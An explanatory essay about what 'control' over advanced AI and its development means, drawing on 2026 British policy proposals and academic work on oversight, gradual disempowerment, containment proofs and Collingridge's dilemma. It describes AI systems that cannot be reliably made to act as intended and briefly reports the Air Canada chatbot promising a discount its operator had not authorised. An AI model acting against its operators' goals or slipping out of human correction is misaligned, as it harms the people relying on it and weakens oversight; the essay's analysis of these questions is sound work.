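# What controlling advanced AI development means, and whether regulation can aim at it

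## What is being controlled, by whom and how

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of members of parliament that nations should rally behind one principle: "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Britain holds the presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on artificial intelligence (AI) at their summit that November. The Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, listed four guardrails for the compact:

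- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Governments and the public hear about the risks, and developers are open about what they know and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, that it serves science and medicine, and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

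Other politicians use similar words. Ten weeks earlier, 22 leaders and ministers from countries including Norway, Germany, Kenya and Singapore signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published. They wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Such statements can be unclear, because "control" can refer to control of a machine, an industry or the course of a whole society.

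### A system, its development and a society

Burnham's principle and the guardrail about stepping in concern control of a system, meaning that someone must be able to direct, correct or stop AI systems that already exist. Burnham also warned that AI is advancing towards systems that could build themselves, and *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (ABC News, 2026) reports that he wants human control "at every level" of AI development. This is control of development, the ability to decide which AI systems companies build, how fast, and under what conditions. The guardrail about a force for good concerns societal control, the ability of people and institutions to set and reach their own goals in a world with advanced AI.

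These three kinds of control are easy to confuse. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that writers often blur losing control of AI systems with losing the ability to influence the world in desired ways, and that many imply the first leads to the second without explaining how. It is possible to have one kind of control without either of the others.

A hospital that licenses an AI model to draft letters to patients controls that system if its staff can correct every letter and its IT department can switch the model off at any time. But the hospital has no say in what the developer trains next. Being able to switch the model off also doesn't help much if every hospital in the country has let its clerks go and can't manage without it. Chin and colleagues point to a similar argument by Kulveit and colleagues (2025), who describe how economies, cultures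 and states could drift away from human preferences through many small AI disruptions, without a dramatic takeover.

Control of development can also exist alone. A company may decide everything about its next model, from the budget to the release date, and still be unable to make the finished model behave. The heads of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, told Prime Minister Andy Burnham that they know of no method that ensures a model consistently acts as its developers intend (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, as reported by Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). The people whose work and schooling the model will change also had no part in the company's plans.

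A country that builds no advanced AI and has no influence over those who do could still have societal control alone. Nobody there could correct or stop a model running in a foreign data centre, but its laws could leave verdicts to judges and lessons to teachers, its food supply could be independent of AI, and its voters could change any of this. Chin and colleagues allow for this case, since on their account people can keep control of what they care about without direct control over AI systems. It is unclear how long the country could keep such control. Burnham told the same committee that attackers had used AI tools against Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, and such attacks can hit victims that have not adopted AI.

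Chin and colleagues argue that control is always relative to a particular person or group, so one may have it in a situation where another has lost it. Burnham's principle refers only to "humans", so a world in which one chief executive directed every AI system would satisfy its wording. Burnham clearly does not want that, and said that elected governments serving the public must shape AI's future. The US president, Donald Trump, also wants humans in charge, but disagrees about which ones. He has dismissed the need for international guardrails, and posted in September 2026 that the only control AI needs is a strong and smart president.

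### How a developer makes a frontier model

Most of the current debate is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Anyone who wants to intervene in their development needs to know roughly how that development works.

Advanced AI development starts with inputs, which *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review of terms in the field, lists as compute, data and labour. Compute is the computation that specialised chips carry out in large data centres. Data means enormous quantities of text, computer code, images and other material. Labour is mostly the work of researchers and engineers. A government can restrict the sale of chips or require a permit for a data centre, since both are physical and expensive. Data is harder to control because anyone can copy much of it from the open internet.

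Training follows, usually in two stages. In pre-training, the chips run the model over the data and adjust its parameters, the many billions of numbers inside it, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next in a text. Nobody writes the resulting abilities in by hand. In post-training, the developer refines the model for particular tasks, for example by rewarding answers that people or automatic graders score highly. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review commissioned by governments, found that gains in ability increasingly come from post-training, according to heise online's summary, *AI Safety Report 2026*. An official who looks only at pre-training will therefore see less and less of what makes a model capable. Someone could intervene before a training run, by capping its size or requiring notice of it, or during the run, by requiring a halt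 if a test gives a worrying result.

Developers find out what a model can do largely by testing it. Their own staff, and sometimes outside evaluators, look for dangerous abilities and try to get around the safeguards. The company then decides whether and how to release the model. If it keeps the model on its own servers and sells access, it can watch how people use the model, restrict them, or withdraw it. If it publishes the parameters, anyone with enough hardware can run a copy, and the company has no practical way to recall every copy. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes developers combining safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring, so that the failure of one does less damage.

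A company can use a new model internally, including for AI research, before releasing it to customers. If inspectors check the model only at release, it may already have been used this way.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems helping to build more capable successors, which do the same in turn. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on the day of Burnham's statement, calls the growing delegation of research to AI "AI R&D automation" and notes that people often reserve "recursive self-improvement" for full automation, with no human intervention. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, an explainer for the news site Axios, likewise defines it as a model's ability to build better versions of itself without human guidance. Partial automation is already under way. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center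 for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), described leading companies using their own systems to speed up research, so that each generation contributes to the next. According to the AI Security Institute, AI agents now write and run code and carry out experiments, and in some projects propose and test their own ideas, while people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

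This is why Burnham spoke of a tipping point. As long as people do the research, controlling development means influencing them through their budgets, deadlines and legal duties. Once AI agents do most of it, controlling development also requires controlling a great many running systems.

### Questioning, criticising and constraining

Outsiders who want a say in what developers do can question them, criticise them or constrain them.

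Questioning means demanding information and reasons. On the Saturday before his statement, Burnham spoke by telephone to Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind. He pressed both on what they were seeing in their own research, how concerned they were about the pace of progress, and what governments should do. Questioning takes little effort and can begin at once. It can also reveal a danger early, and it gives others a developer's reasons to dispute. But the developer decides what to disclose, and the questioner can't check the answers over the telephone. Even a full and honest answer doesn't change the company's next training run unless somebody changes their mind.

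Criticising means publicly contesting a development decision in a way that may change it. Mark Brakel is policy director of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the risks of AI. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) welcomed the leaders' September call as a first step. He argued that countries should also press companies to limit their use of recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers have found out how to make it safe. He must mean the looser sense of the term, since recursive self-improvement in the strict sense does not yet exist. He also warned governments against shielding the companies from liability. Public criticism can work when a developer worries about its customers, its staff or its standing with lawmakers, and it can bring up an option that officials left out. It cannot compel anyone, which is presumably why Brakel addressed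 much of his statement to governments. Critics also need the facts that questioning brings out, such as the existence of a training run, before they can object.

Constraining means setting binding limits on what developers may do. For example, the European Union's AI Act puts legal duties on companies that supply "general-purpose AI" models, so which companies have those duties depends on how the term is defined. A limit can apply to testing or disclosure or, more ambitiously, to the pace and capability of new models. Constraint works even on developers who disagree, which questioning and criticism cannot guarantee. But it depends on both. Lawmakers who have not questioned developers will not know where to set a limit or whether anyone is keeping to it, and if nobody is free to criticise a bad limit, it may stay in place for years.

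The same demand can move from one category to another. The September call asked companies to adopt "mandatory pre-deployment testing". The word "mandatory" has no force in an open appeal, so a developer can ignore it. If a legislature banned the release of untested models, the same demand would become a constraint.

### Regulation and the parts of a control system

Regulation covers more than constraint. In one of the most widely used definitions, the legal scholar Julia Black describes it in *Critical Reflections on Regulation* (2002) as a "sustained and focused attempt to alter the behaviour of others". The regulator has at least a broad result in mind and measures behaviour against a stated standard or purpose. The attempt may involve setting standards, gathering information and modifying behaviour. The definition does not require a state, so an industry association that inspects its members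 is regulating them. It excludes market forces, because nobody intends them, and Burnham's calls to the laboratories, at least until they become a sustained effort.

Most people who demand AI regulation probably mean something narrower. In *What is regulation?*, Koop and Lodge (2015) studied the most-cited articles on regulation in six social science disciplines and found that few defined the word. Scholars nonetheless shared a typical case, in which a public body sets binding standards for the economic activities of private companies, monitors them, and imposes sanctions.

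Under Black's definition, regulation that does not work is still regulation. Control is a stricter term. In the tradition that Black takes from cybernetics, the study of self-correcting systems, it means the ability to keep a system within some preferred set of its possible states. Scott, in *Regulation in the Age of Governance*, sets out the parts of any such arrangement as Hood, Rothstein and Baldwin described them in 2001: a standard or goal, some means of finding out what is actually happening, and some action that brings things back towards the standard. A thermostat has a set temperature, a thermometer and a switch for the boiler, and if any of them is missing the room is not under control. In ordinary regulation the parts are a legal rule, an agency that monitors, and penalties. Scott adds that different bodies often hold them. In most rich democracies the legislature writes the rule,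 a mixture of departments, agencies and private bodies monitors, and the courts punish. The United States is unusual in how often it gives all three roles to a single agency.

A government could therefore regulate AI for years without controlling it. The proposals of autumn 2026 are strongest on standards and information. Burnham's guardrails contain a goal (AI does what people want) and several sources of information, including incident reports and independent checks, but no stated consequence for a developer who fails a check. The call published by the President of the Republic of Finland proposes an international institution that would set standards, enable verification, and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Convening states is a start, but it would not itself stop a training run. These are opening positions, and negotiators may still add penalties.

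One measure in Burnham's announcement did specify what is controlled, by whom and how. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill tightens security rules for data centres and for essential services such as health and energy, requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and raises the fines for breaking the rules. But it regulates organisations that might be attacked, with or without AI, and does not affect decisions about which models to build.

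A legal rule's regulatory target is the thing, act or actor it applies to. In this report, control counts as a coherent target if a rule about it makes clear who must control what, outsiders can observe whether they comply, and a regulator can act on what it observes. The political slogan "Humans must always retain control over AI systems" fails the first condition because it leaves open which humans must have control and, as Burnham used it, what they must control. A court could do little with it. A ban on releasing any model that an independent evaluator has not tested comes much closer. It makes the developer responsible for the release, outsiders can check whether the evaluator's report exists, and the regulator can block the release.

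A rule can have a coherent target that doesn't serve the rule's purpose. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* uses the term "governance misspecification" for rules whose wording picks out something that does not match, or no longer matches, what lawmakers care about. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" and first set the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. The target was coherent, because officials could measure a machine against the threshold and refuse a licence. But computers kept getting faster, and officials had to change the threshold six times within a decade while the restrictions became less and less effective at keeping computing power from the country's adversaries.

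## Whether one definition of control fits every use

Chin and colleagues tried to write one definition of control that would work for a thermostat, a delivery company, a government and the whole of humanity. They had noticed that papers about losing control of AI rarely explain what control is, which makes it hard to tell what people would be losing. Engineers have had definitions for decades, but those suit machines with measurable inputs and outputs, and a teacher can be in control of a class without either.

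They define being in control as being able to "set plausibly attainable goals" and "reliably achieve those goals". A goal is a state of the world, or a range of states, that someone wants. It can't be something that is certain to happen anyway, so nobody controls the sunrise, even if they want the sun to rise. A lottery winner doesn't control the lottery either, because they couldn't win it reliably. Choosing goals matters as much as achieving them, so someone who could achieve anything, but only on another person's instructions, would not be in control.

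From this Chin and colleagues derive four requirements:

- **Goal-setting.** Whoever is in control can set goals, and can change or drop them when circumstances change.
- **A working loop.** They have some system that senses what is happening, decides what to do, intervenes, and then senses again.
- **Requisite variety.** The system has enough different responses to meet the disturbances it will face. The term comes from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby. A boiler too weak for a blizzard lacks requisite variety, and so does a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year.
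- **Aligned sub-goals.** The parts of the system, including any people in it, pursue aims that serve the main goal.

The loop resembles a regulatory system, which consists of a standard, monitoring and correction, but it mainly adds goal-setting. A thermostat with a jammed dial still keeps the room at 20 degrees, but the people in the room have lost some control because they can no longer choose 18.

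### Who controls a training run

Suppose a frontier developer wants to start a training run that will occupy most of its chips for three months. The country's regulator is entitled to advance notice of such runs and can fine companies that mislead it, but it cannot forbid a run. The public elects the legislature that wrote these rules.

The company can set a goal. Chin and colleagues treat even Google DeepMind's long-term aim of building artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across most kinds of mental work) as plausibly attainable. Changing the goal may be harder. By the time the board meets to approve the run, the company may have rented the chips, promised the model to customers and raised money based on it. If the board would go ahead whatever its safety staff said, the company has lost part of its control. Chin and colleagues give the example of a tourist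 who refuses to leave a blocked road and so misses the flight and loses the holiday.

The regulator takes its goals from the law. It can aim to know about every large training run, but it can't plausibly aim to prevent the dangerous ones until the legislature gives it the power, which a deadlocked legislature won't do. The public is in an even weaker position because it never meets to decide anything about the run. Voters can back a party that promises to restrict training, but most of them won't know that this company is planning this run.

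Inside the company, the loop of sensing, deciding and intervening is fast. Engineers watch the model's errors fall during training, and save and test copies as they go. If a test goes badly, they can stop and return to an earlier copy. Their weak point is sensing, because no developer has a good model of what a half-trained network has learnt. Chin and colleagues draw on a theorem by Conant and Ashby (1970), which they take to mean that a good decision-maker needs a good model of what it is trying to influence. The company's loop therefore works well for controlling cost and test scores, but much less well for controlling whether the finished model will behave as intended.

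The regulator sees what the company sends it. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) cites a 2024 draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which developers would have assessed the most serious risks "at the latest before starting a final training run" and again at milestones during training. Reports like these would reach the regulator in time to act on them, but the regulator in this example has no way to intervene in the run, so its control loop is broken however good the reports are. The public usually hears about a run when the company releases the model, after the run is over.

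In assessing requisite variety, Chin and colleagues distinguish intrinsic variety, what a system can do, from effective variety, what it will do in practice. Only effective variety counts towards control. A powerful boiler won't keep a house warm in a blizzard if its owner has set it never to exceed half power. Similarly, the company can stop the run at any hour, but if it would never do so while a rival was ahead, that option doesn't count towards its control in that situation.

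A regulator that can only issue fines may deter a company from lying about a training run, but it has no response to a company that truthfully reports a dangerous one. A regulator with enough staff to examine one risk assessment a month will also fall behind if twenty companies file at once. The public has elections, but Chin and colleagues point out that these come at fixed intervals while opinion changes all the time. Elections every four or five years are too infrequent for voters to respond to a three-month run, and voters must use the same vote to express a view on taxes, hospitals and many other issues.

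Their best parallel for alignment inside the company is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. NASA launched it on a cold morning although engineers had warned about its rubber seals, and everyone on board died. Investigators found that a target of 24 flights a year had pressured the whole agency. Launching quickly was supposed to serve the shuttle programme, but it worked against launching safely. A training team with a fixed release date is in a similar position.

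The regulator can't command the company's engineers, so it has to rely on rules and incentives. Chin and colleagues imagine a delivery driver who earns a bonus for scanning each parcel at the right address. The driver scans the parcel and keeps it. A company can similarly file every risk assessment on time and change nothing about its training runs. Voters keep a government roughly in line by threatening to remove it, but a legislature, a regulator and a board stand between voters and the training run, and any of them may have other priorities.

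So who controls the run depends on the goal. Chin and colleagues express this with a function *f*(*g*, *s*), where *g* is a goal and *s* is a system for reaching it. The function gives "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system is likely to achieve it. Someone is in control of a goal *g* if *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes for at least one system *s* available to them. The company has such a system for the goal "finish a more capable model within budget", but probably has none for "train a model that never helps anyone attack a power grid". The regulator controls whether it knows about honest companies' runs, but not whether those runs happen.

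Control also depends on the level of the goal. The *Titanic* could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments but not with five, so the crew could have lost control of parts of the ship and still reached New York. Similarly, the public may have no say over this training run and still keep control of something it cares about more, such as having human judges, if the legislature can limit how anyone uses the model afterwards.

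Chin and colleagues argue that several parties can lose control at once, so any control the company loses does not necessarily pass to the regulator or the public. If the run produces a model that nobody can correct, all three are worse off.

### Whether the definition is too broad for law

In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that the airline's policy did not allow. Chin and colleagues count this as a loss of control because part of the airline's system pursued an aim (presumably seeming helpful) that did not fit the airline's own. They accept that under their definition loss of control is an everyday event, as when a person misses a train or a government loses an election. They think this is a strength because it directs attention to whether a failure stays small or spreads to more important goals.

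A definition this broad would be much less useful to a legislator. If the law required developers to report every loss of control, the regulator would receive many reports of minor errors about refunds, and the serious reports would be harder to find. Existing law can already deal with most small failures. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate the passenger for negligent misrepresentation without needing a definition of control.

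Besides being broad, the definition relies on the terms "plausible" and "reliable", which Chin and colleagues deliberately leave undefined. Whoever sets the goal decides what they mean in context. That is reasonable in a general theory, but in a statute it would let a company choose the standard for judging its own conduct. A regulator would also count as having gained control if it gave up on preventing dangerous runs and aimed only to keep a list of them.

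The definition also applies whether or not the developer's goal is good. A company that set out to build a model for breaking into hospital computers, and succeeded, would be fully in control, so a law that required developers to be "in control" in this sense would not prohibit what it did.

Chin and colleagues were trying to explain how people lose control, and did not offer their definition as legal text. Still, they insist on asking who is in control and at what level, which is useful to anyone drafting a rule. Unlike Burnham's principle, the rule "The developer must be able to halt a training run within an hour" answers both questions, and an inspector could check it. But a rule that specific no longer needs the general definition, because it already states who must be able to do what, and how quickly.

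### Control and oversight

Manheim and Homewood instead narrowed the concept. They worried that laws and standards use "control" and "oversight" interchangeably, so that a company can claim one when it has only the other, or neither. In their scheme, control acts directly on a system, before or during its operation, to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of management and policy. It finds failures, corrects them, or gives people reasons to avoid future ones. They call the two together "supervision".

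Low-level automation of a car's fuel injection is control. It works too fast for a person to supervise, so engineers build in its limits beforehand. When a bank spots a fraudulent payment a day later, it is exercising oversight, which is enough because the bank can reverse the payment. Reporting an accident is also oversight, although it does nothing for the people already hurt.

The two accounts classify the measures around a training run quite differently.

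| Measure | Chin and colleagues | Manheim and Homewood |
|---|---|---|
| Software that halts the run when a test result crosses a limit | Part of the company's loop | Control |
| Engineers who watch the run and can pause it | Part of the company's loop | Active oversight that triggers control |
| Experts who attack a saved copy to find its weaknesses | Sensing | Preventive oversight |
| A regulator's power to forbid the run | Part of the regulator's loop | Oversight, because it is governance |
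| Liability for harm the model causes later | An incentive that shapes the company's goals | Oversight |

Applied to the row about forbidding the run, Manheim and Homewood's scheme implies that a regulator never has control, even if it can stop a company from training anything at all. What politicians call controlling AI development would count as oversight. Yet such a regulator would easily meet a definition of control that Manheim and Homewood themselves quote from the management literature, "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". Their usage makes sense for an engineer documenting a product, but it is awkward for deciding who governs an industry.

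What counts as control also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Manheim and Homewood describe an automated factory line with a human inspector at the end. The inspector oversees the system if it consists only of the line, but is one of the system's controls if it includes both the line and the inspector. They say that management chooses which definition to use. A company under a legal duty to have "control" could therefore comply just by redrawing the boundary. As a remedy, they propose that companies document each method, including the risk it addresses, the conditions under which it works, how it can fail and when someone will review it.

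Other writers use the words differently. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which sets out a framework for human oversight, counts a radiologist correcting an AI-written report before it causes harm as "real-time oversight". It adds a systemic layer, in which a designer watches for a model's performance drifting over many tasks, and a compliance layer, in which an officer might order retraining. People who use AI agents also differ in what they want from control. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (2026) compared discussions in two Reddit forums. People in the forum about the OpenClaw agent software mostly wanted permissions, resource limits and ways to undo mistakes. People in the forum about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, were more concerned with trust and with who was responsible for what, which a spending limit would not resolve.

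These disagreements are partly about words, but Manheim and Homewood make one substantive point. Oversight meant to prevent harm requires control. An expert may discover before release that a model will help people make weapons, but this prevents nothing unless someone can then change the model or withhold it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) reaches nearly the same conclusion from a legal perspective. It warns that oversight can become "formal compliance rather than substantive control", and recommends giving reviewers live access to logs and test results, clear routes for raising problems, and possibly the authority to suspend a system. In *No, we're not getting meaningful oversight of AI*, a post about the paper with Homewood, Manheim hoped that better standards would make it harder for companies to claim oversight that isn't happening or can't happen.

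### Losing control when nothing escapes

People could lose control of their societies even if all of this supervision worked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because they depend on people to function. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for around 70% of output. A government that needs its citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has reasons to educate them and avoid angering them.

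Kulveit and colleagues think the dependence on people may matter more than the deliberate steering, and that we overlook it because we have never seen a society without it. The closest example is a state funded by oil, which needs less tax from its citizens and can ignore them more easily. If AI systems did most of the work, other states would become more like this. Elections might continue, but politicians would have less to fear from neglecting voters.

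This can happen without any AI system seeking power. A firm that keeps people in charge of decisions loses business to a firm that lets faster AI systems decide. Countries face the same pressure from their rivals. Remedies can also replace one problem with another. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people are no longer poor, but they depend on a state that doesn't need them. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be rich but have little say, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford land, energy or food.

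Suppose now that the company's training run goes perfectly, and the finished model does exactly what its customers ask. Thousands of firms and the tax office use it to replace staff. No system escapes, and no supervisor misses a warning. Kulveit and colleagues say that society can drift even while each system "successfully follows the local specification of its goals". This would not be a failure under Manheim and Homewood's categories, but it would be under Chin and colleagues', because the public is becoming less able to set and reach its own goals.

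*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a risk with no single agent and no single defining event. This is awkward for regulators, who usually need an event to attach a rule to. The paper concludes that much of the work would have to happen downstream, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people can still meet their needs. A rule about starting training runs would be imprecise, since nothing would single out one run as the harmful one.

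Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that feedback in the scenario only ever makes things worse, and society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". Real people organise, strike and change their minds, and they react to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door that people can still choose whether to walk through.

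That is a fair criticism, though Kulveit and colleagues did consider resistance. They argued that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that AI-powered policing could eventually make protest useless. But these arguments are most convincing for the later stages, when people have already lost most of their leverage. In the early years, workers can still strike and voters can still vote governments out. Jedlička's objection makes an irreversible outcome look less likely, but the pressures toward it remain, and Jedlička accepts that societies could also respond with serious conflict.

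### Whether control is desirable, or even possible

The philosopher Sven Nyholm (2022) questioned the assumption, made in most writing on the subject, that more control over AI is better. Nyholm observed that self-control is usually good but control over another person is usually bad, with slavery as the extreme case. If some humanoid robots became persons, or even represented them, controlling them completely might be wrong or at least distasteful, but failing to control them might be dangerous. Nyholm suggested not building such robots without a very good reason.

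Vacek (2023) replied that nobody needs complete control, because a machine whose owner dictated its every action would lose most of its usefulness. People should want limited yet considerable control, which they often have over one another without doing anything wrong. An employer, for example, may check an employee's work but has no say over the employee's religion. Chin and colleagues would avoid the dilemma differently, because they hold that people don't need direct control over AI systems.

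Nyholm's worry arguably applies more directly to control of development than to control of today's models, because a regulator that forbids a training run is controlling researchers and engineers, who are undoubtedly persons. Vacek's answer also applies here. A regulator may legitimately stop a dangerous run, as a building inspector may close a site, but that doesn't entitle it to decide what the researchers may think or publish on other subjects.

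Watson and Brezovec (2025) make a more radical objection, which Chin and colleagues quote and answer. They build on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who described social systems as producing and reproducing themselves according to their own logic. On this view, an outsider cannot command a political system or a public debate, only "perturb" it, and the system then responds in its own way. Watson and Brezovec call control a fantasy and recommend "attunement", which means learning how a system works and intervening in ways it can absorb.

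Chin and colleagues reply that watching how a system behaves, shaping its conditions and nudging it is control under another name. A delivery company manages its drivers this way, and it mostly succeeds in getting parcels delivered. Chin and colleagues also fear that without the word "control" there would be no way to distinguish people who can steer a system towards their goals from people who can't.

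The reply is good, but Chin and colleagues' own definition requires that people achieve their goals *reliably*. If a perturbation sometimes produces the desired result and sometimes its opposite, Watson and Brezovec are right about that case, whatever one calls it. Not every case is like that. Governments noticed that certain chemicals were thinning the ozone layer, agreed to ban them, and the layer began to recover, which is hard to describe as a fantasy of control. We need evidence about particular technologies to tell whether AI development would respond as predictably.

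### The argument from computability

A last objection comes from mathematics. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) uses this result to argue that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will harm people.

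The proof works by contradiction. Suppose that somebody has written a perfect checker, *Harm*(*P*, *x*), which always correctly answers whether program *P* will harm people when it runs on input *x*. Now take any program *T* and any input *i*, and write a new program *N* that does two things in order:

1. It runs *T* on *i* in isolation, where *T* can't affect anyone.
2. If *T* stops, it does something harmful.

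*N* harms people if *T* stops on *i*, and otherwise never reaches the harmful step. Applying the checker to *N* would therefore show whether *T* stops. This would solve the halting problem for every *T* and *i*, which Turing proved impossible, so the perfect checker can't exist.

Roman Yampolskiy (2020) collected arguments of this kind in *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* and added a paradox. If someone orders a perfectly obedient AI to disobey, it can obey only by disobeying, so perfect obedience is impossible. Yampolskiy concluded that people cannot fully control advanced AI.

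The proof about harm is sound, but it shows only that no checker can correctly judge every program, not that any particular program is impossible to check. Programmers routinely prove that specific software will never do specific things. A checker can also answer "don't know", and a cautious developer can run only the programs that pass. However, such a checker will reject some safe programs, and perhaps most of the useful ones.

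The result also assumes unlimited time and memory. If a program may take only a million steps, anyone can find out whether it stops within that limit by running it. Real computers are finite, so for them the question is answerable in principle. In practice, the calculation could be impossibly long, and a program's effect on people also depends on a world that no test reproduces exactly. These practical difficulties are greater for some systems than for others.

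The paradox about disobedience shows only that nobody, soldiers included, can follow every conceivable order. It rules out absolute control, which Chin et al. and Vacek had already given up.

Manheim and Homewood cite an older result in control theory that poses a more serious problem for actual AI models. To control a system, an engineer needs to know how it works and get enough feedback from it. Unlike fuel injectors, frontier models don't currently meet these conditions, at least when they work on open-ended tasks in changing surroundings. Manheim and Homewood report that some researchers think robust control of such models is fundamentally impossible, while others think it may require new designs. One line of research aims to build AI systems whose makers could prove claims about their behaviour using a reliable model of the world. If it succeeded, it would not contradict Turing, because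 it would cover only systems designed to allow such proofs.

The computability argument applies even less to control of development. A training run is a physical process that a company's board can refuse to start, and that a regulator with the right powers could cut short, without first predicting everything the finished model would do. No theorem prevents either from acting, though they may lack the information to know when they should, or the will to do so while a competitor is ahead.

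## What earlier technologies show about controlling development

A company's board or a regulator may have the power to stop a project without knowing whether it should. This is part of what the British researcher David Collingridge called the dilemma of control in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it, and by the time the harms are obvious, "control has become costly and slow".

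Croy (1996) discusses Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 people could easily have changed how they built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today the harms are well known, but whole cities depend on cars.

Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, reviewed the literature on "responsible innovation", a movement to make science and technology serve society's needs. They found that its writers often cite Collingridge's dilemma but neglect most of his remedies for it.

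### Keeping mistakes cheap

Collingridge assumed that people will make mistakes. The philosopher Karl Popper had argued that science advances by finding errors in theories rather than proving them true. Collingridge likewise denied that anyone could fully justify a decision about a new technology in advance, so he preferred decisions that are easy to correct. He called a decision corrigible if people can discover quickly and cheaply that it was a mistake, and can undo it before it does much damage.

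Much of his other advice follows from this. A country should support several technologies so that it can drop one without disaster. It should be wary of projects that take years to build, come in very large units, need a lot of money at the start and depend on specialised infrastructure. Collingridge found these features in nuclear power, high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. Large units may be cheaper to run if the decision to build them was right, but they are very expensive to change if it was wrong.

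Limiting entrenchment also helps. Entrenchment happens when other technologies, businesses and habits come to depend on a technology until nobody can change it without changing them too. Cautious planning can make entrenchment worse. Collingridge described electricity planners who built extra power stations in case demand grew. Consumers used more electricity because it was plentiful, so demand did grow, and the planners seemed to have been right. Competition has a similar effect, because rivals who all expect the same future try to reach it first and stop looking at alternatives.

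Collingridge also wanted governments to rely less on experts, who tend to be too optimistic about their own technology and often work for the organisations that build it. Genus and Stirling mention Robert Kehoe, who dominated the study of environmental lead in the 1930s so thoroughly that his findings determined the limit for safe exposure, which turned out to be wrong.

Questioning and criticism help people detect errors, but they contribute much more to control when decisions are corrigible, meaning that errors can still be fixed without excessive difficulty. Suppose an outside researcher finds that a new AI model gives dangerous advice about medicines. If the developer runs the model on its own servers and has kept the previous one, it can switch its customers back that afternoon. If it has published the model's parameters, or if thousands of clinics have reorganised their work around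 the model, the criticism is just as correct but much harder to act on.

Errors take the least effort to fix when they are found before anything is built. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, point out that research on responsible AI mostly examines systems already in use, and that outsiders know little about how organisations decide whether to build a system. They think these early decisions are a neglected opportunity to intervene.

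Croy argues that Collingridge's advice to follow the most corrigible path undermines itself. Corrigibility costs money, because someone has to monitor the technology and correct the errors. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it either, so the advice would have been useless to a car maker. Knowing that mistakes will happen is also not enough, because they may be too small to be worth preparing for. When a problem is urgent, as in the search for an AIDS cure, accepting less flexibility may be reasonable. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, go further and suggest that if people took Collingridge's criteria seriously, they might stop developing new technologies altogether.

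Croy responds that total ignorance is rare. By 1990, people could predict the effects of electric cars much better than anyone in 1908 could have predicted the effects of cars. Even modest predictions help developers judge where corrigibility is worthwhile, and Croy suggests always including some corrigible options among those under development. Frontier AI is probably also partly predictable, since each new model resembles earlier ones enough for developers to anticipate some of its problems. Some of the costs of flexibility are easy to work out. A hospital that keeps its clerks for a year after it starts using AI to draft letters knows what it will pay them, even if it doesn't know whether it will need them.

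### Whether "control" is the right word

Genus and Stirling admire Collingridge but think "control" is a problematic name for what he wanted. The word suggests an operator standing outside a machine, whereas the people who fund, build, buy and protest against a technology all help to shape it. Genus and Stirling prefer to talk about care, solidarity and, above all, accountability.

They use accountability to mean both blaming a company after something goes wrong and requiring developers to explain now why they are going in one direction and not another, even if nobody can yet predict a particular harm. Groups that usually have no say should be among those who can demand an explanation. They criticise the European Union's research policy on these grounds, saying it treats innovation as good whatever kind it is. Officials tend to start with a technology that powerful organisations already favour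 and then look for problems it might solve. If they started with the problem, they might choose a different technology.

Responsible innovation aims to prevent this. Its advocates want innovators to explore possible consequences, invite a wide range of people to discuss them, reflect on their own motives, and change course in response. But Genus and Stirling warn that inviting the public to take part can leave the main decisions unchanged, because others may already have made them. For example, a health ministry might sign a ten-year contract for an AI model and then invite a hundred citizens to discuss how hospitals should use it. The citizens could spend a month on consent forms without discussing whether the ministry should have signed the contract.

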